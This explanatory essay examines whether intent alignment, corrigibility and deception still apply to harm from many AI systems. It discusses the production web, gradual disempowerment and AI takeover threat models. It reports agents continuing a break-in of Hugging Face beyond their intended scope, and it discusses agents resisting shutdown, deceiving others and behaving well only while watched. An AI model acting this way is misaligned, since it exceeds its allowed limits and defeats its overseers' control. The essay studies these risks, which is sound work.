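# Which alignment concepts still apply when AI harm comes from no single agent's goals

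## What alignment concepts assume, and what harm without an author is

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of its ideas were developed for a simple case, in which someone builds or uses one AI system and the danger is that it pursues the wrong goal. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with a single system, often with the implicit assumption that only one human is involved.

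Some harms do not fit that picture. Thousands of AI systems may each serve their own users acceptably and still together produce an outcome that no user wanted and no system sought. It isn't obvious whether words like "aligned" or "deceptive" apply to such a case, because that depends on what the words require.

### Three definitions and what they need

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property in a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The operator is a principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts.

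Christiano's definition of alignment depends mainly on whether the AI is "trying" to do what H wants. His model is a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H. An assistant who misreads an instruction, buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, or fails to see that an action has a bad side effect is still aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better but not more aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear how to ascribe a motive to an AI system, and he thinks "what H wants" is an even bigger problem than "trying".

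Corrigibility concerns how an AI system responds when the people in charge change their minds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the expectation that a capable goal-directed system will resist correction, because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps that goal and keeps running. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

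In the formal model by Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary utility *U_N*. If somebody does, it receives utility *c_high* for shutting down and a smaller amount for carrying on. If *c_high* is too low, the agent gains by keeping the programmers from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. In the simplest version, the two incentives cancel when *c_high* equals the best value of *U_N* the agent could have reached without a press, but they found no proposal that met all their conditions.

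The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers think people can also deceive inadvertently. Many others disagree and use "mislead" for the wider idea that includes inadvertent cases.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies a version of the intentional definition to software agents. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. In the paper's example, S is strong 90% of the time, and T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is to defend when strong and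 retreat when weak. Its best policy is always to defend, so that T believes it is strong. The test for intention is what S would do if T were certain not to attack. S would then retreat when weak and gain the extra point. This shows that S defends when weak in order to prevent an attack, which counts as intentionally causing T's decision not to attack.

Some definitions of deception are looser. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves out intention and asks whether an AI system's signals produce false beliefs, but it still requires an outcome that fits the system's objectives and benefits the system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a behavioural definition from Park and colleagues that doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or goals. On this definition, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs "in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth",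 though the word "pursuit" still suggests that something steers towards the outcome.

In their original forms, intent alignment, corrigibility and deception all assume a system with aims, one that tries, resists or intends. They also assume a second party toward whom the system acts. For intent alignment and corrigibility, this is the principal (Christiano's H in the first case, the programmers with the shutdown button in the second). Anyone can be deceived, but alignment researchers care most about deception of the people who oversee the system.

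The concepts also assume a standard that exists before anyone sees the result. H already prefers oranges when the assistant goes to the shop, and the proposition is already false when S gives its signal. Corrigibility is a slightly odd case, because its purpose is to cope with programmers who got the goal wrong. But those programmers still decide in advance who may correct the system and what pressing the button means.

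### Harm without an author

Diffuse harm is harm that meets three conditions:

- It comes from AI systems that many separate people or organisations deploy, each for purposes of their own.
- No person and no system aims at it.
- No single contribution decides it. Take any one away and the harm stays roughly as it was.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide AI risks by who is accountable for them. One of its categories, "diffusion of responsibility", is closely related to harm without an author. The paper points out that there may be no such thing as "the creator's intent" when several systems, built with different objectives, jointly produce a result. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in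 afterwards and reverse the damage.

Three other cases have the same shape, and they differ in useful ways.

Job applicants have AI systems write their applications, and the applications get better. Once nearly all of them are good, employers can no longer tell from a good application whether the applicant is capable, even though no applicant intended this.

Competing sellers each let an AI system set their prices and instruct it to earn as much as it can. The systems settle on high prices without agreeing to, and buyers pay more.

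Critch and Russell tell a story in which firms automate their management and then nearly everything else, because a firm that keeps human workers cannot match the prices of one that doesn't. The automated firms come to trade mainly with one another, and people gradually lose influence over the economy.

Harm of this kind is easy to confuse with other AI harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, distinguishes four kinds of risk. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A system can also cause harm without knowing it, as when an agent that runs a power grid burns out a line because it was unaware that the line needed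 maintenance. Structural risks are harms that come from the interaction of several parties and would have happened even if a single person had behaved differently, or a single system had been better aligned or more tightly controlled.

That last test is nearly the same as requiring that no single contribution decides the outcome. With misuse or a malfunction, there is usually a person to stop or a part to repair. With the job applications there is neither, because removing one applicant's AI system would leave employers just as confused. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) draws a similar line based on where a behaviour comes from. Scheming and sycophancy come from one agent together with its tools and surroundings, while cascades and polarisation come from agents acting on one another and can involve agents that are individually aligned.

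A large number of agents is not enough to make harm authorless, however. In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, several OpenAI agents recognised that the break-in was outside what anyone had intended and carried on, one of them noting "task impossible, peers doing it". They were working towards the same break-in, so the harm had authors. Sellers in a human price cartel likewise share a plan to fix prices, and an investigator can look for records of it. The pricing systems may reach the same prices without a shared plan.

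Diffuse harm also differs from harm for which no one is answerable. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how teams and levels of hierarchy within a single organisation can share responsibility until no one person is answerable for what its AI system did. That is a serious failure of accountability, but it can happen with one deployer and one defective system, and restructuring the firm would make the harm's author identifiable again.

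### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea that AI could do harm with nobody at fault entered policy debate largely as a criticism of how people classified AI risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that people were used to dividing these risks into misuse, such as faked videos for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands the road. They objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Both labels also suggest fixing the problem by changing one agent, either by restraining a malicious user or by making an engineer more careful.

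Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim that in many situations the risk would be about the same after any such change. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But the example illustrates the claim even if the railways only possibly had this effect, because the trains worked and nobody misused them.

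AI and structure influence each other. AI can change the situation people are in. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and AI that processes surveillance data well enough might let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the war that followed might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They also mention slower effects, such as markets that tip towards monopoly because AI favours large firms.

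Structure also shapes how people build and use AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

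Structural risk is a broader idea than diffuse harm. The Uber crash had a structural cause but is not diffuse harm, because one company ran the car and one decision about the brake determined the outcome. In the case of the automated firms, the two directions form a loop, since competition pushes each firm to automate and each firm that automates raises the pressure on the rest.

The older labels, misalignment and misuse, are still in use. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) organises its analysis around these two dangers and brings in social factors at the end. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, list structural risks separately but put them out of scope, arguing that each such risk often needs its own approach, along with new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily supply.

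*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, makes a good case against treating structure as a third category of risk, though. It argues that structure is a perspective on any risk. The Uber crash involved incompetence as well as bad incentives. Spreading misinformation with a language model involves malice, but also the incentives that led somebody to release the model. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post's author went further in a later comment, writing that when something goes wrong the cause is malice, incompetence or incentives, often a complicated mixture of all three, and that sorting risks by which one "mostly" applies adds more confusion than it removes.

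*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) also makes a moral objection to these terms. "X-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparable. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to others. Krueger doesn't consider a known side effect an accident, and argues that calling it one excuses companies that should have known better, while calling it "misuse" makes them sound like villains who wanted the result.

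Several readers disputed the vocabulary. Steven Byrnes replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah gave the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example, and added that "structural", rather than "accident", sounds as if nobody was in the wrong. But Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy between accidents and misuse fails, and gave a counterexample. Two countries each tell their AI systems to win a war, the systems do as the generals ask, and between them they kill everyone. By his definitions, that is neither an accident nor misuse.

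Most of this doesn't change the definition of diffuse harm, because its conditions concern how the harm comes about, not who deserves blame. Krueger's point does mean that the word "aims" needs some care, because everybody may foresee that job applications will become worthless even though nobody aims for that. A comment under the *Clarifications* post describes a legal scale that runs from intent, through a known side effect, a known chance of one, and a chance one should have known about, to an accident nobody could have expected. The scale is based on what a person knew about the consequences of their own act, so it is hard to apply here. If my application makes no difference to what employers can learn from applications in general, it is hard to say which consequence I knew about.

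A developer whose model writes half of all applications might alter the outcome with one change to that model, so the harm may no longer be diffuse at the developer's level.

### Judging before or after the outcome

If many AI systems together produce something terrible, that does not mean that any of them was misaligned. As Großmann (2026) explains in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through events outside it, and a system can be misaligned without happening to cause any harm.

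It is easy to call a harm misalignment because intentions are easy to reconstruct afterward. "What the user intended" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the user expected, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody settles which of these counts before the outcome is known, almost any harm can be called unintended, and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. For example, suppose an applicant asks an AI system for a strong application and gets one. If strong applications no longer count for much two years later, someone can still claim that the applicant really wanted them to keep their value.

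Großmann gives the example of an AI system that, in the year 2000, invents the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, its work might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to a catastrophe, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test that looked only at consequences. It is also unclear how far into the future such a test should count consequences. Negligence law avoids the problem by judging an act on what was knowable at the time, and Großmann wants the same for alignment.

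Großmann notes that some writers call behaviour misaligned because of its harmful effects on others or its collective results. Used this way, "misaligned" adds nothing to "harmful" as an explanation.

Shah and colleagues use a test that avoids some of this. They count harmful behaviour as misaligned only if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. If an AI's joke about death hurts someone because the AI didn't know they were at a funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. Diffuse harm is hard to classify as either. The number of other applicants using AI this week is a fact outside the system, but a capable model could probably guess that it is writing thousands of similar applications at once. Shah and colleagues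 judge that most harms from many AI systems serving many people would be primarily structural.

Outcomes can still matter, because a target can be an outcome, such as a ceiling on how far prices may rise above costs, provided that somebody states it first. Prices above that ceiling would then be evidence of failure. In the pricing case, each seller gave its own system a target, but nobody set one for the market as a whole.

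## Intent alignment: when every AI system does what its own user wants

Researchers disagree about whether solving intent alignment, so that every AI system tries to do what its principal wants, would prevent a diffuse catastrophe. Some think any AI system that helped cause one would have to fail its own principal, so the catastrophe would be ordinary misalignment on a large scale. Others think competition could lead to the same catastrophe even if every system did what its principal asked.

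Most of this dispute has taken place on web forums, first over a 2021 story and then a 2025 paper. Both sides rely on thought experiments and rough arithmetic, since nobody has yet observed an economy run by AI systems.

### The production web

The story about firms that automate nearly everything comes from Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors have advanced AI. The story begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, and robot-made parts, forming a network that Critch calls the "production web". Within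 a few years the network needs nothing from outside companies, and machines have replaced nearly all its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

For a long time this looks good. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is mainly about whether consumers are worse off. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions, and worried board members can't tell whether their own companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend too much on the companies to stop them. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out.

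Critch tells the story four times, and people die out in every version. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fourth, bargaining programs that trade in a digital currency go through the whole sequence much faster.

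Critch calls what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it recovers when somebody disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can take the lead. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

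Such a process usually has a control loop, which is feedback that pushes it back on course. In the production web, this feedback is competition, which takes business away from any company that slows down. Critch sees two ways to intervene and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to make sure that each agent strongly prefers to keep people alive and in charge. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure or give the companies more cooperative ways to deal with each other. He also thinks some robust processes are good, and would welcome a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

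The production web fits the definition of diffuse harm well, since removing one company changes almost nothing. But the story counts against intent alignment only if the companies' AI systems are intent-aligned, and Critch's description makes that doubtful. He writes that the systems' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to yield productive business practices, and that doesn't sound like trying to do what the owners want.

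### Are the firms simply misaligned?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made this objection in the comments under the post. She wrote that the management systems in the story are not aligned with their individual owners, so the story shows the usual kind of failure. She accepted that systems aligned with different users might get stuck in an outcome that is worse for all of them. But she added that the users could ask those systems to design more cooperative successors, so the problem of cooperation might reduce to aligning one system with one user.

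Critch asked how she knew the systems were misaligned. Was it because the story ended badly, or could she point to a particular decision that went against a system's user? The question is fair because it's easy to infer misalignment from a bad outcome.

Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned automated chief executive would make as its company stops benefiting people. An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains this behavior, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. Christiano asked why the company wouldn't give them to its shareholders, who need to eat. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. If the chief executive foresaw that the company would stop benefiting people, it could tell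 the board.

In Critch's answer, the boards themselves give up the meetings. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, whose corrections keep it close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, and rivals are cutting back on theirs, so the board tells the chief executive to act without meeting first. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law doesn't make that easier. Critch considers the chief executive highly aligned with its board because it is following the instruction to go faster.

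Christiano disagreed completely. He wrote that it is "a paradigm example of being misaligned" for a system to keep him happy with each decision while it drifts away from what he really wants. The same goes for a system that takes his property and won't return it unless he checks in every day, or one that behaves well only while he can check and that understands its actions will kill him. He called these central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent. He did agree that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

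The board wants a chief executive that doesn't drift from its wishes and a company that doesn't fall behind, and it can't have both while rival boards skip their meetings. Suppose the chief executive keeps trying to do what the board wants after the meetings stop. It will have less information and make more mistakes, but it is still aligned by Christiano's definition, which requires only that it try. It is hard to see, though, how a very capable system could let its shareholders run out of oxygen by mistake. If it cares less about what the board wants once nobody is checking, then Christiano is right and it was never aligned.

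In the third possibility, each chief executive knowingly makes the best choice open to its board, given what the other companies are doing, and the combined result is terrible. This is the version that would really test intent alignment. Critch seems to have meant this when he said that going faster forces tradeoffs the board wishes it didn't have to make.

Part of the dispute was about whether alignment comes in degrees. Critch thinks it does, and he thinks it is dangerous to treat nearly aligned systems as aligned. He pointed out that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The example assumes that small faults multiply and nobody corrects them, which may or may not be true of companies. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he thought the systems in the story weren't even approximately aligned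 with their shareholders.

Another commenter suggested that when a system goes wrong without check-ins, the effort they require indicates how misaligned it was to begin with. It was only slightly misaligned if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, and badly misaligned if each one takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his newsletter, thought the story needs failures of both intent alignment and coordination, and that it stops being very plausible if we get much better at either one. That seems right for the production web as Critch wrote it.

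### How large a handicap?

Critch worried that companies and people who care about human values would lose out to those who care only about growth. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. In his example, everyone else saves and invests 99% of their income, while he saves 95% and spends the rest on things people value. He estimated that his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

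A simple model gives a smaller loss. Say that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. If the whole economy grows by a factor *G* at an average saving rate of 99%, then the wealth of somebody who saves a fraction *s* grows by *G* to the power *s*/0.99. Dividing by *G* gives the change in that person's share:

*G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1) = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

So Christiano would lose about a third of his share, not half. To lose half, he would have to save only about 91.5%. The correction strengthens his argument. He added that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

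The argument depends, though, on how much oversight slows a company's growth. Critch's boards fall behind because of this slowdown, not because their owners spend too much. By the same arithmetic, if keeping people in charge makes a company grow more slowly than average by a fraction *d*, its share changes by a factor of *G*^(−*d*). After 10,000-fold growth, a 4% handicap leaves it with 69% of its original share, a 10% handicap with about 40%, and a 50% handicap with 1%, though even then it would be 100 times as rich as it was at the start. Christiano's conclusion follows if the handicap is a few per cent, and Critch's follows if it is closer to half. Neither had evidence about which it would be.

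A board that meets once a month while its rivals close deals in seconds could easily be at a large disadvantage. But if the board can trust its AI system to act in its place, the company can move at full speed and the disadvantage almost disappears. Competitive pressure therefore depends partly on how good intent alignment is. This supports Christiano's view, as long as boards can tell that their systems are trustworthy. If they can't, careful boards will keep checking their systems and fall behind.

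The calculation also assumes that people keep what they own. Christiano thought that if competition did cause serious harm, the most obvious ways would be a race for space without secure property rights or a war between blocs.

In a later forum discussion, one participant described a harsher contest. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its system the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The participant predicted that Team A would survive but its people would no longer be in power. A sceptic asked why only one team could survive, and argued that Team B barely loses anything if alignment is solved, because its system could seek power in the same way, leave the final say over its resources to the people, and spend a tiny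 fraction of them on keeping the people alive.

Critch also made an argument about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within the first, a subculture arises that cares only about efficient production, and it makes the first culture richer. The second culture copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to make the leaders meet and agree on limits, and eventually the producers in the two cultures cooperate better with each other than the cultures do.

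Christiano asked for an example, and asked why American widget makers would share their methods with Chinese ones when a firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them. Critch replied that even monopolies would charge each other less if both gained from it. But this is ordinary trade, and it doesn't show that two industries can coordinate better than the countries they belong to.

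### Honest advisers and a few governments

Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, argued in the same exchange that a few states control most of the world's economy and even more of its AI and computing industries. These states regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If intent alignment works well enough that a leader's own AI system doesn't lie about a coming catastrophe, the leaders will learn that they are going to die along with everyone else. There are few enough of them to bargain, and they are powerful enough to make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller actors.

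Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He gave about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single AI system or group. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it really hard to imagine competition between company boards leading to extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments.

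Another commenter tried to describe a catastrophe in which the AI advisers are honest but wrong. Governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly intent-aligned but not very good at handling conflict. The systems openly recommend hair-trigger threats to leaders, sincerely believing this is the best strategy. The leaders trust them because they perform so well at other things. Something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman answered that AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast such a risk.

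This is a good example of intent alignment without safety, but it isn't a clear case of diffuse harm. With only two countries involved, either one could probably prevent the war by keeping its weapons under human control.

### Gradual disempowerment

The argument took a broader form in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities and without AI systems working together to seize power. They make six claims:

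1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want at the moment, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
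4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will be better at collecting the rewards.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when rich companies influence the law.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. In the end they may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most important. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Such an economy has to produce things people want because people are most of its customers, and they can buy things mainly because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

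They say something similar about states. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. The closest thing to a test is the "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This is evidence for the second claim, but it only shows what happens when a state needs its citizens' taxes less, because it still needs some of them as soldiers and officials.

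Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs and practices that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear when those communities failed. If AI systems can produce, spread and consume culture among themselves, an ideology could survive without keeping its human followers alive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps thanks to capital income or government payments, but their share of economic power shrinks and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a seemingly rich economy, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The board with a 50% handicap ends up with a hundredth of its original share but a hundred times its original wealth, so it is disempowered only in relative terms,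 unless the price of what its owners need rises more than a hundredfold.

Fixing one social system can also put more strain on another. If AI takes over most paid work, a state could solve the immediate economic problem by taxing the profits and sending everyone money. But citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed revenue from them.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" much more broadly than Christiano does, to mean the degree to which a system, whether an AI or a whole society, satisfies what people want. A market can therefore be misaligned without trying to do anything. They say society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its own local instructions. In Christiano's terms, every AI system could be intent-aligned while society became worse and worse for people.

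### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would be disempowered. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some of them will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to people who own things. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push those wages down to about the cost of the computers the systems run on, because it is easy to make more AI systems. They will then have nothing left to save. If their wages stay higher than that, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. People's own AI systems can also invest on their behalf.

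Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. If people have most of the money, producers of culture still have to please them. He thinks people who fall for harmful AI content will visibly do badly and lose influence, and that others will copy those who flourish.

Davidson also finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few states and AI companies lead the field, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If those people have truthful AI advisers, they will know what is coming. They will also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Since the process is gradual, there should be time to respond as problems appear. Davidson thinks all humans could lose power even if researchers solve alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

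Kulveit replied under the post that formal power doesn't always remain real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the monarch now has almost no say over the taxes. Centuries ago, monarchs had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. Kulveit suggested that people who nominally own the AI economy could lose real power in a similar way. Another reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power smoothly or unnoticed, since Charles I was executed after losing a civil war and James II was deposed. The reader thought the comparison fit a violent AI takeover better than gradual disempowerment.

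Kulveit also discussed whom a government's AI systems are aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, its officials may just approve what the systems decide, and no human principal has much power. If they serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic starts to turn into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the first problem coming and change the systems' goals. They might, but that could lead to dictatorship.

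Kulveit also argued that capital income makes people depend more on the state, since the state enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson didn't see why this would be worse than today, when property already depends entirely on the state. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can still earn money, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems like a good answer, because wages give people some protection against bad government that people who live on capital don't have.

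Duvenaud's argument about investment was weaker. He noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even if they had excellent AI advisers. Another participant pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson thought the rules would mainly help the people who are allowed to invest, which would concentrate power in fewer human hands.

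Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several geopolitical blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and gives them an edge over other people, so companies invest less in truthfulness. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and some come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on goals of their own. People hear warnings as personal attacks. To keep up, everyone has to use systems that deliver a little of what they want and divert more than 99% of the resources to other ends. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, although he still thought such large cultural changes unlikely. But systems that divert this much aren't intent-aligned. When he tried to write a version in which alignment is solved, he had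 to suppose that companies stop offering truthful AI because their customers don't want it.

The outcome Davidson considers more likely is still a problem for anyone who hopes intent alignment is enough. He says power could become concentrated without anyone grabbing it, because the people who own capital and control AI let markets and competition run their course. Each owner's AI system would serve its owner faithfully, and everyone who lived on wages would lose out. That could also be a diffuse harm. If Davidson is right, intent alignment may protect people who have AI systems and capital, but it does little for everyone else.

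### Would people let it happen?

In a more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both include only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out negative feedback, such as people noticing what is happening and organising against it.

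Jedlička expects that people who lose their jobs to AI could form a resistance movement, while people whose income depends on AI could form a bloc to defend it. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the results to differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different. His term "social singularity" means a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting advanced AI, possibly before it arrives.

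This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide slide, but a weaker argument that people would keep their power. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of the machine breakers was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change that. They also discuss how AI-run security forces might predict and stop unrest.

The paper does discuss negative feedback. It considers attempts to use one system to correct another, such as a state that regulates markets or redistributes income, and argues that these can backfire. But it says little about organised political conflict, which could probably achieve more while companies and governments still need people's work, because people have more leverage then.

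### What the disagreement depends on

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit distinguished two senses. In the modest sense, an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. In the very ambitious sense, it does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He agreed that gradual disempowerment would require AIs to be misaligned in the ambitious sense, but thought it could happen even if they were aligned in the modest sense. This cleared up some of the confusion, but Davidson replied that even modest alignment would leave him much less worried.

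*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) suggests asking instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. LaCroix uses the economics of principals and agents to argue that misalignment can come from a system's objectives, from what the parties know, or from whose interests count. In the production web, the boards' problem is mostly a lack of information, since they stop checking, and the public's problem is that it was never the principal.

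Intent alignment doesn't rule out every catastrophe that the principals would hate. A system can try to protect its principal from a collective disaster and fail, because the outcome depends on what thousands of other systems do. The system should at least warn its principal, and Christiano and Shulman are right that this rules out stories in which aligned systems quietly go along with extinction. But a principal who has been warned may still be unable to prevent the disaster.

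So it matters how many actors have to agree. Shulman and Davidson think a few governments and companies would be enough. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by different governments, but not indefinitely. Shulman said his argument could fail if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

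The number also depends on the harm. A few leaders have a strong reason to prevent their own deaths, but much less reason to prevent a slow decline in everyone else's share of wealth and influence, and some of them would gain from that decline.

The last disagreement is about whether bargaining gets easier as everyone's AI advisers improve. Kosoy thought aligned systems could help design cooperative ones, and Davidson expects AI to help leaders reach agreements. Critch doubted this would happen without much more research on bargaining. One reply to Davidson noted that there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation, so two well-advised sides can both still hold out for more. Davidson also described a problem with verification. One country's AI system might need to inspect the code and training data of another country's system before trusting it, but the second country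 won't allow this in case the first system passes on what it learns.

People may not listen to good advice, either. Steven Byrnes has suggested, half seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that AI serving the preferences of unwise people won't create wisdom out of nothing. Byrnes wrote that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and asked why a leader like him would listen to an AI. Following an AI system's advice can also lead a person to lose control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this formally, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The adviser in the model optimises for something other than that person's power, so it isn't the faithful adviser that Shulman had in mind.

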